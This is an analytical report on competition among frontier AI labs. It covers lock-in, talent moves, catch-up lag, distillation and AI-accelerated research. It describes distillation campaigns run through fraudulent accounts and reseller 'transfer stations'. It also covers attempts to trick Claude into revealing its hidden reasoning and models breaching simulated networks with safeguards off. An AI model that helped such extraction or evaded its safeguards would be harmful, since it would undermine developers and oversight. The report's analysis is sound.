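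The French authority thinks the data barrier is particularly high for general-purpose assistants and those that deal with news. In professional work, a client's own files might replace a large store of usage data. So far, the data feedback loop hasn't stopped others from reaching the frontier. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts eight developers whose models offer the best available quality for their price, compared with two developers three years earlier, and finds that a model usually keeps such a position for only a few months. User data seems to help particular products more than it protects the overall lead. It could matter more once agents do most of the work and their rare errors become the main problem.

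### What keeps customers from leaving

Customers may stay with a company even when its data gives it no advantage and a competitor has a better model, partly because people tend to use the assistant built into products they already have. Microsoft builds Copilot into its office software, Google builds Gemini into Android phones, and Meta builds Meta AI into WhatsApp. Google has also agreed to supply the models behind Apple's new version of Siri. An independent lab has to persuade people to install another app, or pay another company for prominent placement.

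The owner of a popular product can also shut competitors out. In January 2026 Meta stopped other companies from offering general-purpose chatbots through WhatsApp's service for businesses. The European Commission ordered it to restore access by June while an investigation continued (PPC Land, *France flags lock-in risk*). In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) counts 29 Google products connected with Gemini and 18 Microsoft products connected with Copilot, and fears that these connections will let the companies that already dominate phones, email and search dominate personal agents too.

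But default placement has not been enough to win the market. OpenAI and Anthropic built two of the three most popular assistants without owning a phone operating system or an office suite. Meta AI had less than 5% of the market in May 2026 despite being built into some of the world's most popular apps, although that figure may not count people who use it only inside those apps.

Personal agents could be harder to leave than chatbots. An agent that has worked for someone for a year may know their travel habits, their colleagues and how they like their emails written. It may also have permission to use their calendar, bank and shopping accounts. Someone who switches has to teach the new agent all this and connect every account again. The French authority warns that this stored history makes switching harder, and that tools for transferring it still have serious technical limits. Common technical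 interfaces would make reconnecting the accounts easier, but they wouldn't transfer what the old agent had learned.

Companies have more to redo when they switch models. A bank that uses a model to check loan documents has written instructions for it, tested it for errors, trained staff and obtained approval from its security team. A new model may be better on average but make different mistakes, so the bank has to repeat much of the testing. The OECD adds that as agents become more embedded in companies' computer systems, security concerns could further raise the cost of switching and favour large suppliers that sell AI and security together.

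### How readily customers switch

Individuals can easily try competing products. In the survey *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82% of respondents used at least two chat assistants and 53% used at least three. The respondents were unusually interested in technology, so the proportions are probably lower among the general public.

Market shares have also changed quickly. Sensor Tower, a firm that measures app use, found that ChatGPT's market share had dropped below half for the first time (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, June 2026). *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (凤凰网, 2026) puts the shares at the end of May at 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million.

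ChatGPT still dominates when measured by visits. The research firm Graphite estimated that it had over 81% of visits to six chatbots' websites and apps in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). The two firms cover different products and months, but much of the gap probably arises because one counts monthly users and the other counts visits. Someone who opens ChatGPT every day and Gemini once a month is one monthly user of each, but makes about 30 times as many visits to ChatGPT. Many people have an alternative they don't use much, which still constrains OpenAI because they could switch quickly if ChatGPT became worse or more expensive.

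For software developers, the best evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where an application can reach many companies' models through one connection, so switching takes little technical work. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found frequent turnover among the leading models. More firms were using several models than before, but most still relied mainly on one. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 36% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month of its data, which was in spring 2026. Developers seem to pick one model for a job and replace it when something better appears.

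Low prices can draw customers away in large numbers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares two periods on OpenRouter. From May to September 2025, closed models, whose makers keep the trained parameters private, handled about 80% of the text and cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American labs handled only 23%, although the two figures aren't fully comparable.

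The labs' share of spending fell much less. If the 2025 prices still applied and all the other models cost as little as the open ones, that 23% of the text would account for about 70% of spending. Total use of the labs' models also kept growing. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* concludes that switching costs slow customers from leaving but don't stop them once the difference in price or quality is large enough.

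OpenRouter's customers are also the most likely to switch, since they chose a service designed for switching. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that large companies with negotiated contracts are missing from the data, and that companies with tested integrations probably move more slowly. Lock-in therefore gives the leaders some time to respond to a better rival. It is hard to say how much time they get with large companies, because these contracts are private.

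### Skilled staff and the knowledge they take with them

Korinek and Vipra count talent among the key inputs for building a foundation model, along with compute and data. Few people have helped train a frontier model, and they know things their employers don't publish, including which promising ideas failed. This knowledge is expensive to produce because labs spend most of their research compute on it, but employees can easily take it to a competitor.

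Companies would pay so much for a recruit's knowledge because it could save them even more on computing. If one recruit's knowledge let a rival skip work equal to 5% of Anthropic's $4.1 billion bill for research and training compute in 2025, the rival would save about $200 million.

Meta made the most aggressive offers. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI lab. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that such sums were for a small number of senior roles and weren't simply signing bonuses. That summer, The New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. These extreme cases are a poor guide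 to ordinary pay in the industry.

Meta's models have since moved closer to the leaders'. The new staff may have helped, but Meta also had plenty of compute, so the two effects can't be separated.

People stay at a lab for reasons besides money. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in May 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. These figures predate Meta's largest offers, but they suggest that a smaller lab could keep its staff better than richer competitors.

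A large company can also hire a start-up's founders and leading researchers as a group without buying the company. It pays the start-up for a licence to its technology, which compensates the investors. Microsoft did this with Inflection AI in 2024. In July 2025, after OpenAI's plan to buy the coding start-up Windsurf failed, Google paid about $2.4 billion for a licence to Windsurf's technology and hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. Nvidia made a similar deal in December 2025 with Groq, a designer of AI chips, for a reported $20 billion.

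Investors are more willing to fund a start-up if they expect they can sell its technology and team. But such a deal can leave an independent competitor without the people it needs to develop its next product.

California law makes it easier for individuals to leave. Most leading American labs are based there, and since 1872 the state has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a rival. A researcher can leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic within days. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-compete clauses in Britain to keep some staff from working for competitors for up to a year, on full pay. Models lose their lead within months, so much of what a researcher knows could be out of date by then.

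Evidence from other industries suggests that non-compete clauses matter, but only moderately. Michigan unintentionally began to allow them in 1985, and Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming estimated in 2009 that inventors there became about 8% less likely to change jobs, compared with inventors in states where the law hadn't changed. California's employers can still sue people who take secret files, but it is much harder to stop former staff from using what they remember, such as which experiments failed. In August 2025, Elon Musk's lab xAI sued a former engineer, alleging theft of trade secrets before the engineer took a job at OpenAI.

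Anthropic is the strongest example of staff using a leader's knowledge to compete with it. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and five years later it had overtaken OpenAI in revenue and on several measures of model quality. More recent founders have had trouble keeping their teams. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and raised about $2 billion within months. In January 2026 two of its co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and its chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta a year later.

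Compute has also become a bigger obstacle for founders. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI when a frontier model cost far less to develop. A team leaving today could know just as much about training models but would need billions of dollars' worth of compute to compete with its former employer. Departing researchers' knowledge is now more likely to help another rich company than to create a new frontier lab.

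## How quickly rivals catch up

A rival can learn a good deal from a leading lab without hiring anyone who has worked there, by reading what the lab publishes, studying how its models behave, and training on their answers. Catch-up lag is the time a follower takes to reach a level of capability that the leader has already reached. It is also roughly how long the leader can charge extra for a new ability before somebody sells the same thing for less. Recent estimates of the lag range from about two to seven months, depending on the test and on how strictly researchers count.

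### Catching up on a smaller budget

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Zhipu has stayed within months of the leaders on many tests.

Rivals can close part of the gap by waiting for training to become more efficient. If training efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a lab with a tenth of the leader's training compute could match the leader's result after log 10 / log 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months, provided it learns of each improvement. After six months, efficiency gains would have made up a factor of only 2.4, and the lab would need to find another factor of about four elsewhere.

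Hardware usually gets cheaper too, although a rise in chip rental prices in 2026 offset some of this. The cost of running a finished model falls quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match frontier models from a year or less earlier.

Followers also use published research. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has a new design for attention, the part of a model that relates the words in a text to one another. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, writes in the newsletter Interconnects that a closely related design appeared in late 2024, that academics did much of the work on it, and that Alibaba and Nvidia now use similar designs. Moonshot says its design changes, together with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to train as Kimi K2.

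Leading labs publish less than they used to, but competitors still learn from product launches what can be done. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first model that reasoned at length before answering, in September 2024. Within months, several other labs had reasoning models, some trained with several times less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Labs spend most of their research compute on experiments, so knowing which approach works saves a lot of money, even without the details. Competitors learn some of the details through reverse engineering and from staff who move between labs.

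Epoch AI doubts that copying alone can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Leaders also read their competitors' papers, and a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more on experiments than on final training runs, so they can't be copying everything.

### Distillation

In distillation, a lab sends a strong "teacher" model many prompts, saves the answers, and trains its own "student" model to imitate them. The student gets worked solutions that the teacher's makers may have found only through expensive trial and error. Labs routinely distil their own large models into small ones that cost less to run.

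Distillation can pass a lot of ability from teacher to student. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a hard American mathematics exam. After training on R1's answers, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, though one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Around 4 billion tokens of output can be enough. Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. In the example above, that could make up most of the missing factor of four.

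Distillation has limits, though. A student model may do well only on tests that resemble its training data. Labs also increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, which still requires a follower to build the practice tasks and pay for the compute. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, expected distillation to matter less for this reason.

American labs say that Chinese competitors distil their models on a huge scale without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, though it attributes only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, adds a later accusation by Anthropic that operators linked to Alibaba generated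 another 28.8 million. All of these figures are Anthropic's own counts.

People disagree about how much distillation has helped the followers. In a joint US advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI call it the core of six Chinese companies' strategy. Some of their details are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September.

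The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert argues in Interconnects that distillation contributed little to K3, and that Moonshot solves many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic released Fable 5 only about five weeks before Moonshot launched K3, so Fable's answers could have shaped only the last stages of training. That gives Lambert's argument some support, though Moonshot could have distilled older models for longer. SCSP itself warns that benchmark scores can't show how much of the gains came from distillation and how much from the companies' own engineering.

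### How leaders protect their lead

Secrecy is the easiest way for leading labs to slow rivals down. Epoch AI can estimate the training compute of most leading open-weight models fairly confidently, but it lists the figure as unknown for many closed ones. Labs also try to hide the full text of a model's reasoning from users, because it makes especially good training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how people who train other models on Claude's outputs try to trick it into revealing this text.

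Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs. The terms are hard to enforce, particularly across borders. Chinese labs reach Claude through "transfer stations", resellers that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. Some of these resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them, so a lab can buy Claude's answers without opening an account. Since February, Anthropic has disrupted campaigns by seven labs based in China.

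The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for new accounts that reach maximum usage immediately, and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. This could work, but a lab that mistakes a heavy user for a distiller will give a paying customer worse answers.

Restricting access to a model is a stronger defence. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. But a lab that keeps a model from the public gives up most of the model's potential sales, so restricting access protects a technical lead better than a commercial one.

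### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure the lag by finding when the leader first had a model as good as the follower's. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The leaders had passed that level 153 days earlier, on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. The previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5, had scored 150.0.

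Epoch AI repeated this kind of comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found that the best open-weight model was four months behind on average. It randomly resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the scores, and counted a follower as level with an older leader if the follower came out ahead at least 5% of the time. Requiring a strictly higher score would raise the average lag to six months. The difference can be large for a single model. Counting Kimi K2.6 as level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2, would reduce Kimi's lag from 153 days to 74.

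Raschka compares plain scores on a different index, from Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out. This figure is best compared with Epoch AI's strict average of six months. The followers may have gained ground, since Moonshot released two strong models between the two measurements, but the measurements also use different indexes.

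Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, used benchmarks of the time to measure how long open models took to pass the first closed model of each generation. DeepSeek took 8.5 months to pass o1-preview, which began the reasoning generation. In the generation of agents that followed, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six months. The researchers conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each generation.

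Three generations are too few to establish a trend, and Epoch AI's figures point slightly the other way. Its average lag for open models was three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and then four months. The methods differ in that SemiAnalysis measures how long rivals take to match one early model, while Epoch AI measures the followers' average lag over time.

On cybersecurity tasks, followers are usually further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the previous version, GLM-5.2, matched four-month-old closed models on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert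 about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Followers may find it harder to match the leaders on long tasks than on short ones, though AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, general index, average for January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the strict rule) |
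| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Open models against the first closed agent models | 4.8 to 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

AISI estimated the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, so it had narrowed on AISI's tests. It has stayed roughly the same since. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the Chinese model, released in October, comparable to one that Anthropic had released in June.

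### Why the estimates can mislead

Whether a follower has caught up can depend on the benchmark. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 had matched OpenAI's o1-preview by its release in January 2025, a lag of 130 days. On SemiAnalysis's benchmarks, R1 scored 12 points below o1-preview, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May, a lag of more than eight months.

Developers can also train for popular benchmarks by building practice tasks that closely resemble them. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, so its four-month estimate is probably too low. Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests, yet the firm's staff preferred Fable for their daily work. An average score can hide this sort of weakness, so Lambert prefers to look at each benchmark separately.

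A lag also depends on when it is measured. It grows by a day every day until a follower releases something better, then drops suddenly. Headlines about open models "catching up" tend to appear after a follower's release, when the lag is shortest. The gap in ability, by contrast, reopens whenever a leader releases a stronger model. For example, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, whereas OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

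The leaders' best models may not be public at all. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable 5. Followers hold models back too, so the gap between the labs' private models is

private lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

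If a leader releases a model 114 days after training it, and a follower releases a comparable one 30 days after training, a 93-day gap between the releases means the follower finished training 177 days later. The 30-day figure is hypothetical, and outsiders rarely know either delay. Closed labs probably wait longer on average because they do more safety testing, so release dates most likely understate their lead. The hidden part of the lead matters more for research than for sales, because a lab can use an unreleased model in its own research.

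### Competing from a few months behind

A follower can take customers without reaching the frontier. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on cyber tasks that both models solved every time. A customer with such a task has little reason to pay for the better model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* quotes an investor who expects open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' queries.

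Open weights increase the pressure on prices because many companies can sell access to the same model. Some licences limit this competition. According to *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), DeepSeek allows almost any use, but Moonshot requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement before they sell access to Kimi K3. The leaders can keep charging a premium only for tasks that cheaper models can't yet do, so they need to keep developing more capable models.

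This competition depends on decisions by a few companies. Chinese labs released weights partly to win users and attention abroad, and could stop once they have both. Meta championed open models in 2024, launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, and has since released an open version. If the strongest followers stopped publishing weights, they could still compete, but newcomers would lose the models they build on.

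### Changes of leadership since 2023

OpenAI took first place with GPT-4 in March 2023, lost it to Anthropic for a time in 2024, and regained it by the end of that year with o1. After that, the leader changed more often. The table uses the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026.

| Took first place | Developer | Model | Score | Time before another company led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 147.3 | 12 weeks |
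| 9 July 2025 | xAI | Grok 4 | 147.4 | 4 weeks |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 15 weeks |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 3 weeks |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 10 weeks |
| 19 February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2 weeks |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 14 weeks |

Anthropic took the lead with Fable 5 in June, and OpenAI regained it with GPT-6 Astra around the start of September. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were tied for first by late October. Some changes in the lead are effectively ties. For example, Grok 4 beat o3 by less than 0.2 points, but the uncertainty range around each score spans about ten points.

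No company kept the lead throughout, but OpenAI held it for 353 of the 419 days (84%) between o3 and Fable 5. Rivals overtook it, but none stayed ahead for more than a month until Anthropic took the lead in June 2026.

Companies have also caught up after falling behind. In July 2026 Lambert ranked Google's best model seventh among the leading labs' models, behind those of two Chinese developers. Three months later Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index. A company with enough compute and staff can apparently fall behind for a generation of models and then recover.

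The group at the top has still stayed small. Every company that has led the index since 2023 is American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. The only newcomer to take first place was xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, about seven and a half times its estimate for GPT-5. GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 within a month.

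## Whether AI-run research makes a lead grow

Followers have stayed within months of the leaders, but people did nearly all the research in those years. AI now does a growing share of it, so the lab with the best model could also do research the fastest. That would help it build a still better model sooner, and a lead of a few months could become permanent. Researchers call this process, in which AI helps to build better AI, recursive self-improvement.

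### What the argument assumes

Mink, in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, gives the commercial version of the argument. A lab can use a new model before outsiders get it, and can afford to run it on a scale that few others can match. For this to produce a lasting lead, four things must be true:

- AI speeds up the whole research process, including the parts that aren't coding.
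- Progress doesn't stall because new ideas become too hard to find or because experiments need more chips than the lab has.
- The lab can use its best models well before rivals have anything as good.
- Rivals can't copy the resulting models and methods in time.

Labs keep strong models in-house for a while. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access in spring 2026 to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But the labs need sales, and the known delays between training and release are months, not years.

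A lab can't always use its own best model freely, either. In August, OpenAI found early signs that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities and confined it to more secure research systems. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models.

### A constant lag and a growing gap

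A four-month lag matters more when AI improves faster. METR's time horizons illustrate this. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, which models usually finish much faster than people do.

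METR (2026) reported in January that the best time horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that by November the doubling time was about 3.6 months and the best public models reached up to 27 hours. If a leader's horizon doubles every D months, the horizon of a follower L months behind is the leader's divided by 2^(L/D). The table applies this to a follower four months behind a leader that has reached 27 hours. The last row is hypothetical.

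| Doubling time | Leader's advantage | Follower's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 18 hours |
| 3.6 months | 2.2 times | 12.5 hours |
| 1 month | 16 times | 1.7 hours |

The follower is four months behind in every row. Whether that lag would also grow depends on what the follower can do with AI of its own. Suppose a lab that is four months ahead builds a model that doubles the speed of its research, and count progress in months of work at the old speed:

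- If the follower has to build an equally good model itself, it needs four months. The leader does eight months' worth of work in that time, so the gap grows from four months of work to eight. The follower then works twice as fast too, and covers those eight months in four. It is still four months behind.
- If the follower can rent the leader's model after one month, the gap grows only to five months of work, and the lag falls to two and a half months.
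- If the follower builds an equally good model but has too few chips to get more than a 1.5-fold speed-up from it, the lag reaches seven months a year later.

If each lab's speed depends only on how good its own models are, the follower reaches each level of capability a fixed time after the leader, however fast progress becomes. The lag grows only if the leader progresses faster than the follower does with models of the same quality, because it has more chips, better staff or methods it has kept secret.

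Even a fixed lag could matter a great deal near the end of a rapid acceleration. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Over 18 months, research becomes ten times as productive for the same compute, and the first half of the progress takes about 15 months. A follower four months behind on the same path would be only about 41% of the way through when the leader finished. The 18 months and the tenfold gain are assumptions, so the model illustrates the danger but is not evidence that it is likely.

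A leader would still have to turn such an advantage into a lasting one, for example by using those four months to sign up customers and reserve chips for years ahead.

### How much research AI does

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published estimates of how much of their research AI carries out. OpenAI's method, described in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), uses an AI classifier to review researchers' sessions with coding agents. The classifier estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded and whether anyone had to step in. OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

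In a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI had revised its method by November, and warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they give the agents. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

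The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it excludes the work they kept. If tasks of this length take up a fifth of a researcher's week, having agents complete 46% of them would free about 9% of the week and make the researcher about 10% faster. Time spent checking the agents' work would reduce that gain.

Engineers call this Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took. At Anthropic, human review of the company's code became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

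Anthropic's own estimate covers a wider range of work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs regularly publish how much of their research and development AI performs. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

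The 26% figure doesn't mean research goes 26% faster either. If Claude took over 26% of the existing work and took up no staff time, the staff would finish the rest in 74% of the original time, and research would go 35% faster. If Claude mostly did extra work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as running one more variant of a test, the gain could be close to zero.

To measure the speed of progress, METR researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for about 11 weeks from mid-August. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for much of the change (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the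 range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed and reports that METR credits AI with most of the acceleration. If AI accounts for just over half of the extra speed, AI alone made progress about 1.5 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

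A survey at OpenAI suggests a smaller effect. The median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. In Greenblatt's formula for research speed, which raises labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45, losing that much compute would slow a team by 15%, and losing that many people by 24%. This implies that the agents make research 17% to 32% faster. Researchers may be bad at guessing such trade-offs, and OpenAI may benefit less from agents than Anthropic does, but the result is still a reason for some caution about a doubling.

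AI also helps much less with some parts of research. In OpenAI's records, very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check answers. If choosing what to study remains a human job, it will take up a growing share of a project's time.

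### Why the acceleration might fade

If AI eventually does all the research, better software will allow more or better AI researchers to run on the same chips. But the easy discoveries come first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

Economists summarize this with a number, r, the number of times that software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. To double software quality again, the lab has to multiply its total effort by 2^(1/r). If the number of AI researchers doubles along with software quality, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before:

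- If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long, and progress accelerates. Doublings that start at four months take 2.8 months, then 2, then 1.4.
- If r is 1, every doubling takes four months.
- If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the acceleration fades.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that r was probably above 1, based on past improvements in the efficiency of software such as image-recognition systems. But over the same period, researchers also had ever more chips for experiments. If the number of chips stays fixed and Greenblatt's formula is right, doubling the AI workforce multiplies research effort by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. For progress to accelerate, r would then have to be above 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8.

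People who know the labs well disagree about how much the supply of chips limits research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress to double in speed. Anthropic had suggested they would have to work roughly 40 times as fast, about ten times the fourfold gain it reported. Anthropic's figure would put the exponent on labour near 0.19, and r would then have to be above 5 for research on a fixed number of chips to accelerate.

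Past data doesn't settle whether AI-run research makes a lead grow. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether researchers can make up for a lack of compute, and two reasonable assumptions gave opposite answers. In their basic model, researchers can make up for it. In a second model, which assumes that useful experiments grow along with the largest models, researchers and chips are complements, so extra researchers soon have to wait for chips.

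Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws newer evidence from METR's assessment. Growth in Anthropic's research labour has recently sped up a lot, while growth in its compute has not. If chips were already a strict limit, the extra labour would have made little difference, yet the pace of progress roughly doubled. Davidson thinks that this rules out the most pessimistic views about compute, but that shortages could still slow research later, particularly if the best new methods work only in very large models. Reinforcement learning may also explain some of the recent speed-up, because it made progress easier for a given amount of effort.

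Davidson concludes that the evidence for self-sustaining acceleration is still far from overwhelming. Even without such acceleration, Davidson expects progress to become two to three times as fast once AI does all the research. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

A shortage of chips would limit how fast the leader can accelerate, but it wouldn't necessarily help followers. If AI labour becomes plentiful everywhere and compute for experiments is the bottleneck, the lab with the most compute has the advantage.

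### What followers gain

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. He added that this was starting to happen across the industry (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). If so, Anthropic's rivals are speeding up too, which makes it harder for any one lab to widen a lead.

A follower doesn't need to build a frontier model to get such help. It can pay to use a leader's public model for coding and analysis, or run an open-weight model without needing permission. It can also use these agents to reproduce published methods, so automation speeds up copying as well as discovery. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, all labs would share one frontier and none could get ahead. Real labs publish far less of what they find, and usually after a delay.

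So far, the measured lags fit the case in which followers speed up too. At the midpoints of AISI's ranges, the lag on its cybersecurity tests fell from 8 months for most of 2025 to 5.5 months in July 2026. But if the frontier was moving twice as fast by then, it advanced as much in 5.5 months as it previously had in 11, so followers may have fallen further behind in ability. The comparison is rough because METR's estimate covers one company and a broader set of skills, and AISI's tests leave out unreleased models.

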